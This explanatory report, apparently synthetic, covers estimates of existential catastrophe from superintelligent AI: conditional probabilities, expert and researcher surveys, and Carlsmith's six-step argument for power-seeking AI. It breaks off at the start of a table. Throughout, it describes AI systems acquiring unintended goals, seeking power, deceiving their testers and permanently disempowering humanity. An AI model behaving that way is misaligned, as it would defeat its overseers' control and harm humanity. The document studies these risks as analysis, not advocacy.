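# Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe if superintelligent AI is built, and adjusting the estimate for disagreement and self-doubt

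## What a conditional estimate measures

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers think the result could be an existential catastrophe. This means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a permanent loss of control to AI. An AI system might acquire goals its makers did not intend and take power to pursue them. People might also use AI to seize power or to make weapons that could end civilisation.

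Researchers, forecasters and AI developers have estimated this probability at anywhere from under 0.01% to over 99%. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", a term that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls suddenly mainstream. The estimates are mostly judgment. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) points out that no scientific method can determine the odds, and *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) observes that experts rely on best guesses because there is little empirical evidence.

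Estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. A usable estimate needs an event, a horizon (the date by which the event would happen) and a condition (what the estimate takes for granted). A bare p(doom) usually lacks at least one. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. That estimate has an event and a horizon but no stated condition. It presumably already allows for the chance that no AI capable of killing everyone is built within the decade. Unless we know how likely Hubinger thinks that is, we can't work out how dangerous he thinks such an AI would be.

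### Probability as a degree of belief

No one has built a superintelligence before, so these probabilities cannot be frequencies. They are degrees of belief, which are standardly defined through betting. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the philanthropic Future Fund in 2022, described his own AI probabilities as fair betting odds, meaning he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of the bet. At 15%, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth $15 to him, whether he is buying or selling. Nobody could collect on that ticket, so the bet serves only to define what the number means.

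A person is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about a fifth of the things they call 20% likely occur. Calibration is a property of a long series of judgments, so one outcome barely tests it. A forecaster who gave 10% to something that then happened may have been perfectly calibrated. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Someone who gives every day in a city the same chance of rain, taken from the yearly average, will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

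Percentages are a poor scale for comparing small probabilities with large ones, so much of the later mathematics uses odds. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.60 |

The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, give 0.25/1.25 = 20%. On the log-odds scale, 1% and 99% are equally far from 50%, and the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 10%. If an observation is twice as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it is not, it doubles the odds, whatever they were before, and so adds 0.69 to the log-odds. It would raise a probability of 10% to 18%, but a probability of 0.1% only to 0.2%.

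### Which event, by when

Extinction is the narrowest meaning of "doom". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters, defined it as a world population below 5,000. The organisers asked separately about what this report calls a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. One of them, Ezra Karger, explains the split in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The choice of event matters a good deal. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave AI a median 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction.

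The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which Hadshar notes is strictly broader than extinction. It overlaps with global catastrophe, but neither category contains the other. A pandemic that kills a billion people is a global catastrophe but not an existential one if civilisation fully recovers. If an AI takeover permanently strips humans of any say over the future without bloodshed, it is an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

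That second case, permanent disempowerment, causes most of the confusion. A comment under the online post *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out that even strong permanent disempowerment falls within the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, or "x-risk", though many people would plausibly not call it doom. Others use "x-risk" more narrowly. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses it only for extinction by AI.

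So one person can consistently hold several different probabilities, any of which a newspaper could report as their p(doom). Someone might give 3% to AI quickly killing everyone, 12% to a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive and well fed, and 5% to an AI-assisted war or pandemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity but from which humanity recovers. If these outcomes exclude one another, that person's probability of extinction is 3%, of global catastrophe 8%, of existential catastrophe 15%, and of any of the three outcomes 20%.

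An estimate may also cover only catastrophes with a particular cause. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, meaning the chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) kills or disempowers everyone. It gives a further chance of maybe 8% that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Together, these put the total risk of such outcomes from AI near 11%, about four times the figure labelled p(doom).

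The loosest event is a "very bad outcome" of any kind. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Respondents decided for themselves what else was equally bad. Other questions in the survey defined the outcome more narrowly. Researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different set of researchers gave a median of 10% that human inability to control future AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions, but wording that suggests a mechanism seems to have made the outcome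 easier to believe in, or the two samples happened to differ.

An estimate also depends on its end date. The probability that something happens by 2100 is at least as high as the probability that it happens by 2030, and it may be far higher. A commenter on the post *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models will not lead to AGI (AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), but that AGI will be hard to align when it comes. These people can hold a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100, so they could appear in headlines as optimists or pessimists, depending on which date is used.

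### From unconditional to conditional

An unconditional estimate gives the probability of catastrophe by a date, and so mixes two questions: whether anyone builds the dangerous kind of AI by then, and what happens if they do. A conditional estimate isolates the second. The definition, with the vertical bar read as "given", is

P(catastrophe | superintelligence) = P(catastrophe and superintelligence) / P(superintelligence).

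Suppose two people both put the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. The first thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by then, so their conditional risk is 0.02/0.10 = 20%. The second thinks there is an 80% chance, so their conditional risk is 0.02/0.80 = 2.5%. Their estimates of how dangerous the technology is differ by a factor of eight. Conversely, if both thought superintelligence carried a 20% risk and kept their views about its arrival, they would put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2% and 16%.

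The quotient is too high if the 2% includes catastrophes that happen without superintelligence, such as a pandemic engineered with the help of weaker AI. Using two "by 2050" estimates can also make it too low, because they include superintelligence that arrives in 2049 but exclude a catastrophe that follows in 2055.

A further trap appears with groups, whose results usually come as medians. Dividing one median by another need not give the median of the individual conditional estimates. Take three people:

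| | P(superintelligence) | P(both) | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Person B | 40% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Person C | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| Median | 40% | 2% | 10% |

The median conditional risk is 10%. Dividing the medians in the first two columns gives 2/40 = 5% instead, because the person with the median answer differs from column to column.

Among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median for AGI by 2070 as 13%. Their median for "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined by a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak, was 3.8%. Dividing the extinction median by each of these gives conditional risks of about 1.7% and 6%. When asked directly for the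 risk of extinction by 2100 given each kind of AI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a median of 1% both times. The use of medians may not explain the whole gap, because the definitions of extinction differed slightly between the tournament and the survey, the 0.225% also covers AI that arrives after 2070, and Hadshar found the forecasters' views on AI timelines inconsistent in places. Still, dividing the medians would have overstated the group's conditional estimate, in one case sixfold, so the only safe course is to ask people for the conditional probability itself.

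### What the condition brings with it

Conditioning on an event means considering the worlds in which it happens, including whatever led up to it. If someone builds superintelligence by 2030, then progress stayed fast, no treaty or pause delayed it for long, safety researchers had only a few more years, and roughly today's companies and governments were in charge. The condition that someone builds it eventually also includes worlds in which it arrives in 2060 or 2150, after decades of research, perhaps under an international regime or after a great-power war. Someone who thinks preparation matters will assign a higher risk to the early date, while someone who thinks systems trained on human writing are easier to align than whatever would replace them might assign it a lower one.

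An estimate of the risk if superintelligence is ever built is a weighted average over possible arrival dates. Someone might put the risk at 40% if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and 15% if it arrives later. If they think there is a 25% chance that it arrives by 2030, given that it is ever built, their overall estimate should be about 21%. If news of a breakthrough raises that chance to 75%, their overall estimate should rise to about 34%, even though they haven't changed their mind about the risk in either case.

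A conditional estimate is also about a superintelligence in the world that would have produced it, including any laws, safety methods and warning accidents that came first. For someone who expects the world to respond to danger, this estimate can be very different from an answer to "what would happen if a company switched on a superintelligence tomorrow?", which is about the world as it is now.

Some survey questions include a political assumption. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. They used the question about extinction or disempowerment from the survey of AI researchers, but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes every future in which governments step in.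 Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both polls was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Most of that gap is probably due to who attends such a talk, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added assumption may have raised the answers.

### The contest question

Two essay contests used one of the more carefully worded conditionals. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for work that would change its views on AI. Beckstead's main question asked how likely it was that, if AGI is developed by 2070, humanity would "go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" through loss of control of AGI. Beckstead's answer was 15%. The fund offered $500,000 for analysis that moved this figure to 7% or to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. It almost certainly never paid, because its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange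 FTX, filed for bankruptcy during the contest. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, revived the question with smaller prizes, asking for the probability of "an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system", again given AGI by 2070. Its judges' own answers ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Since they were all answering the same wording, that spread is hard to attribute to differences in definition.

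Under the Future Fund's definition, AGI exists if, for any job a human can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less, or if AI transforms the world as deeply as such programs would. AI that causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential also counts as AGI, whatever jobs it can do. Without that rule, a system that destroyed civilisation before it could do every job would not have met the condition, and the estimate would have left out that catastrophe.

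The question deliberately covers only loss of control, and the fund listed the misuse of AI by people who gain power through it as a separate problem. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry to the second contest, put the answer to the question at about 6% and the risk of existential catastrophe from AGI by any route at about 12%. The question sets a deadline for the arrival of AGI but not for the catastrophe, so a loss of control in 2150 would count if AGI had arrived by 2070.

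Converting Beckstead's 15% into an unconditional estimate requires his probabilities for when AGI will arrive, which he published as 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Hadshar drew a straight line between those points to get about 39% by 2070, then multiplied that by 15% to get an unconditional estimate of 5.8%.

We can convert an estimate of the risk given AGI into one given superintelligence if we also assume that AI could permanently escape human control only by becoming superintelligent. The risk given AGI then equals the risk given superintelligence multiplied by the chance that AGI leads to superintelligence. If that chance is 75%, the 15% estimate implies a 20% risk given superintelligence. If it is 50%, the implied risk is 30%.

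## Estimates published by researchers and found in surveys

The table lists eleven people whose position on AI risk we can trace to a post, a book, an interview or a recording. Two of the entries are in words rather than numbers.

| Person | Estimate | Date | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Reported 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None | None |
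| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | "Everyone dies" | 2025 | Human extinction | None | Someone builds superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | About 35% | 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | None |
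| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Nick Beckstead, then of the Future Fund | 15% | 2022 | Extinction or drastic loss of potential through loss of control | None | AGI by 2070 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | 2026 | Human extinction | None | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
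| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | None |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None | None |

The entries for Yampolskiy, Hinton and LeCun come from Axios, and Amodei's comes from another Axios article, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Only three rows contain a condition. Ord's 10% is unconditional. He thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would take more than a century to arrive, so his estimate of the risk given AGI must have been higher than 10%.

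The estimates in the table are for such different events that their ranking means little. Shlegeris's 35% is more than three times Hubinger's estimate, but it is the chance that AI takes over, not the chance that it kills everyone. He mostly accepts his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's guess that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing every human within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's figure.

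Lists of p(doom) figures usually omit the event and date each estimate refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Christiano's 46% among individual estimates of extinction risk, though it warns that people define doom differently. In the 2023 post that contains the 46%, Christiano gave only 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 22% to an AI takeover. The same list has over 95% for Yudkowsky, over 80% for the researcher Dan Hendrycks, 20% for the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and under 0.01% for LeCun. It gives no event or date for these numbers, so the table above omits them. It also has Yampolskiy at 99.9%, which is odds of 999 to 1, about a tenth of the 9,999 to 1 that 99.99% would imply.

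Hinton's figure varies depending on whether he accounts for other people's views. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. In 2024, Hinton said he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that 10–20% was more plausible given the views of other people he knew. The figure above 50% is his own estimate (what he concludes from the arguments alone), and 10–20% is his adjusted estimate. Most people in the table have not said which kind they were giving.

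### The argument over Hubinger's 10%

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune reporter Forlini (2026). Hubinger publicly backed Coxon. In a post reproduced by TechSpot, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability at over 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

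Many readers didn't believe him. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke describes their suspicions that the researchers wanted regulation, attention or a higher share price. He also describes their argument that anyone who truly held such a belief would be bombing data centres rather than posting. Axios noted that Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Marketing doesn't easily explain the earlier warnings, though. As Goedecke points out, people in the field have written about this danger since the mid-2000s, and researchers were giving similar numbers in surveys years before Anthropic had shares to sell.

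Other critics accepted that Hubinger was sincere but objected to the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when someone with Hubinger's job title says "10%", the public takes it as an expert measurement, though nobody has the data to make one. Gold would prefer researchers to explain the danger without a figure. Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

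According to Axios, people inside an AI company may use 10% to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside compare it with a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash and want to know why anyone is still boarding. A 10% estimate justifies the same bet today whether it comes from ignorance or from crash records, so the public isn't wrong to be alarmed by an estimate based on ignorance. But that estimate should change much more when new evidence arrives than one based on crash records.

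Christiano entered the debate that month, just after joining OpenAI's board. He gave no number this time, but said that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

### What AI researchers answered

Surveys are a better guide to what a whole profession thinks than the estimates individuals publish, because the people who publish a number are an unrepresentative sample. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts said in its *FAQ* (2025) that the 2024 results would come soon, but the 2023 survey appears to be the latest with published answers. Its data were still in use in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed them.

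For that round, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. They asked every participant to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On that assumption, participants divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

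Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether there was a 100-year limit.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
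| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The question in the top row is the closest any large survey has come to measuring the risk given superintelligence, but its condition is weaker. Machines could outperform human workers at everything without being far better than the best humans. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. So for respondents who think the danger comes mainly from superintelligence, the risk given superintelligence should be higher than the figure in the table. We can't calculate how much higher from the published medians, because we would need each respondent's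 answers to both questions.

Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### Why the mean is three times the median

AI researchers' median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%, and their mean answer was 16.2%. Kauk found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Answers can't fall below 0%, so nearly all of that spread is above the median, which raises the mean.

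Ten invented answers reproduce both figures:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 78%

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The two highest estimates make up nearly three-quarters of the sum of all the estimates. If the highest estimate dropped from 78% to 28%, the mean would fall to 11.2% and the median wouldn't change. If the four lowest estimates all dropped to 0%, the mean would fall by less than half a percentage point and the median still wouldn't change.

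The median describes a typical respondent and isn't affected by how high the most worried respondents' estimates are. The mean is the probability you would hold if you were going to adopt the view of a randomly chosen respondent but didn't yet know which one. It depends heavily on a minority with high estimates, and barely changes if the sceptics' estimates are one in a million instead of one in a hundred.

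The choice of statistic also affects what seems to have changed over time. The median answer to the conditional question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same year, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. The two changes are compatible because a conditional estimate leaves out the chance that the technology arrives, but the combination is surprising if less time to prepare makes the technology more dangerous.

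Kauk also asked 241 language models the general question. Their answers clustered closely, with a median of 10.0%, a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. The models learned from human writing that includes the published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, so their answers shouldn't be counted as 241 further expert opinions. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce an average of what people have written, and so give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

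### How much the wording matters

The answers to the conditional question and the general one are hard to reconcile. Extinction is the named example of an "extremely bad" outcome in the conditional question, so one would expect that category to receive at least as much probability as extinction or disempowerment does in the general question. Instead it had a mean of 9%, against 16.2%, even though the people who answered the general question had also answered the conditional one. Some may think permanent disempowerment would not be extremely bad, or that AI could cause a catastrophe before it outperforms humans at everything. The format probably mattered as well. In the conditional question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to disaster meant giving less to something else, while in the general question they entered a single number.

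Question framing had even larger effects on the survey's answers about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to take over all occupations only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. When asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence becomes 50% likely, they gave a date 17 years away, but when asked for its probability by particular years, their answers implied a date 34 years away. Any conversion between conditional and unconditional risk that uses these dates will be similarly unstable.

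The most extreme case comes from a different study, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the median was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they had to fill in "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of death by lightning.

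AI researchers who write "5%" may mean only "small". AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere but the 5% answers were not. This is a good reply to the idea that respondents misreported a settled belief, but a weaker one to the suspicion that many had no settled belief and chose a number that the format made easy. The "1 in X" version of the question is no more neutral, since its list of very rare events encourages people to treat this as another one.

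Estimates also depend on which event the survey asks about. In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, charted by Axios, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% for 2025 to 2030 if companies carry on as they are. That is well above the AI researchers' medians of 5% and 10% for extinction or disempowerment, and slightly above their highest mean of 19.4%, despite covering a much shorter period. However, "catastrophic harm" covers a wider range of outcomes. In 2022, a separate team asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. That figure measures how many people take the danger seriously and can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

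### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took the 2023 survey. If worried researchers were more likely than others to reply, the results overstate how worried the profession is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

Even a fairly small difference in willingness to reply could skew the results. On the conditional question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. The survey would have found the same 58% if only half of everyone contacted held that view but they were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest (58/42 ≈ 1.4). The survey also found that 38% gave at least 10%. If those people were three times as likely to reply as the rest, their share of everyone contacted would be about 17%.

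The case for the 5% median depends on who replied, and AI Impacts has some evidence about that. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and gave less extreme answers in both directions. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate makes the survey slightly too optimistic.

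Respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is the most persuasive check for bias, because these people can hardly have joined the survey to promote a cause. It makes a large bias unlikely, but a modest one could still mean that the true median is a little below 5%. An earlier survey by another team, conducted in 2019 with a response rate of about 20%, found a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome.

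### What AI safety specialists answered

People who work on AI risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

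The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent said that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even without present-day humans. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a serious possibility and not necessarily a bad future. These differences may explain some of the spread.

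Although the question did not condition on AGI being built, the answers should be close to estimates of the risk given AGI by 2100. Every respondent thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2045, so most presumably thought it very likely by 2100, and dividing their risk estimates by a probability near one changes them little. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation between expected year and risk was weak (−0.25).

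Critics objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays promoting some of those ideas, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, but accepted that a meeting about existential risk attracts people who already think the risk is high.

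A 2021 survey shows how much estimates depend on which specialists are asked. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, an organisation known for its pessimism, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%, but the mean was about 80% among MIRI staff and 21% among OpenAI staff. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median was 20% and the mean about 30%.

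Another team surveyed 75 people that year about existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse. This is a broader event than the one Bensinger asked about, so the estimates should have been higher, but the median was 10% and the mean 23%. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. The second team also had respondents choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. When Bensinger excluded MIRI staff and people who gave no affiliation, the median was still 26%, so the difference in MIRI staff explains only part of the gap between the surveys.

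Insiders can misjudge their colleagues' views. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the probability of a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved safety problems above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who did safety or strategy research at those organisations gave a probability above 10% for the nearest equivalent.

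The same contrast appears when groups estimate the probability of the same event. Epoch AI, a research group, describes people who forecast AI progress in 2025, many of them apparently junior professionals interested in safety. Three-quarters of them put the probability of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence above 10%, while 38% of AI researchers put it at 10% or more.

### Who enters the field

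Even a survey of every AI safety researcher could have a selection problem, because people choose careers partly according to what they believe. Suppose 1,000 students read the arguments about AI, reason well about them, and report their conclusions honestly. Of them, 900 conclude that the risk is 2% and 100 that it is 40%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field gains 9 people who estimate 2% and 20 who estimate 40%. The median estimate among these 29 people is 40% and the mean is about 28%, while the students as a whole have a median of 2% and a mean of 5.8%.

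The filter also affects AI developers, but it lowers their estimates. People who think that advanced AI will probably kill everyone are less likely to take a job building it, and some who change their minds leave, as Coxon did. Those who stay have careers, and often shares, that depend on the technology going ahead. Neither AI researchers' lower estimates nor safety specialists' higher ones are therefore a neutral baseline.

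The specialists' estimates may reflect knowledge as well as selection. Some people may have entered the field because they studied the question and learned something that others had missed, in which case their estimates deserve extra weight. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate that from prior inclination, but we can compare AI researchers with more and less exposure to the subject. Those who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to their colleagues', though somewhat higher. The difference is much smaller than the gap between AI researchers and safety specialists, so thinking about the topic does not seem enough by itself to raise an estimate from 5% to 25%.

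## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Survey answers show how worried people are, but not why. Splitting the event into steps brings out the reasons. If a catastrophe requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This equation, the chain rule, holds for any events. Anyone using it has to estimate the probability of C assuming that A and B have happened. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule in six steps to the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His steps have become a common template for arguing about the size of the risk.

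### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

| Premise | What it covers | Probability, given those above | Running product |
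|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Major failure | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
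| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases the 65% for feasibility on other people's forecasts and his own sense of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. He gives incentives 80% rather than 100% because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without strategic planning.

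He gives alignment difficulty only 40%, although he expects a fully aligned system to be very hard to build. A system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and testing should expose many problems before deployment unless the system deceives its testers.

For a major failure to happen, people would first have to respond badly to smaller accidents. Carlsmith still thinks a major failure is more likely than not, because developers vary widely in caution and the careless ones would put pressure on the rest. But a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world could regain control after a failure on that scale, so he puts the chance that such a failure leads to disempowerment at 40%.

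The 5% is unconditional. Dividing 5.1% by 0.65, the probability that people can build APS systems by 2070, gives a risk of about 8% if they can. None of the premises states that anyone builds them. The closest condition is that APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. Given both, the remaining four premises multiply to about 10%. AI researchers have brought their forecasts forward since 2021, so the 5%, which includes the feasibility estimate, is more out of date than the 8% and 10%.

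Even these conditional figures probably understate what Carlsmith would have said in 2021 about superintelligence. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some important tasks. The catastrophe also has to happen by 2070, so a system built in 2065 would have five years to cause it. Carlsmith notes that his numbers would be higher if he set a later deadline or conditioned on sufficiently advanced systems existing.

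He also warns against putting much weight on these numbers. When he used low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no reasons and no new figures for the premises. Shorter timelines can't be the whole explanation, because even raising the feasibility premise to 100% would bring the product only to 8%. A change to the disempowerment premise may be part of it, since he says in his replies to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he has been thinking of revising that premise. An AI capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage may well be capable of taking over, so such damage and a takeover should occur together more often than his numbers allowed.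 If he changed nothing else, he would have to raise disempowerment from 40% to about 78% to bring the product to 10%.

### Where reviewers and superforecasters disagree

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own estimates. They included philosophers such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, and AI safety researchers such as Neel Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%.

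The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, some of whom it classed as AI experts, to assess the same premises. They first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023.

The table leaves out Soares, who used three steps instead of six, and an anonymous reviewer who gave no figure for alignment difficulty. The last column is the product of all the steps except feasibility, so it shows the risk if people can build such systems by 2070. All figures are percentages.

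| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Major failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated overall | Product without feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
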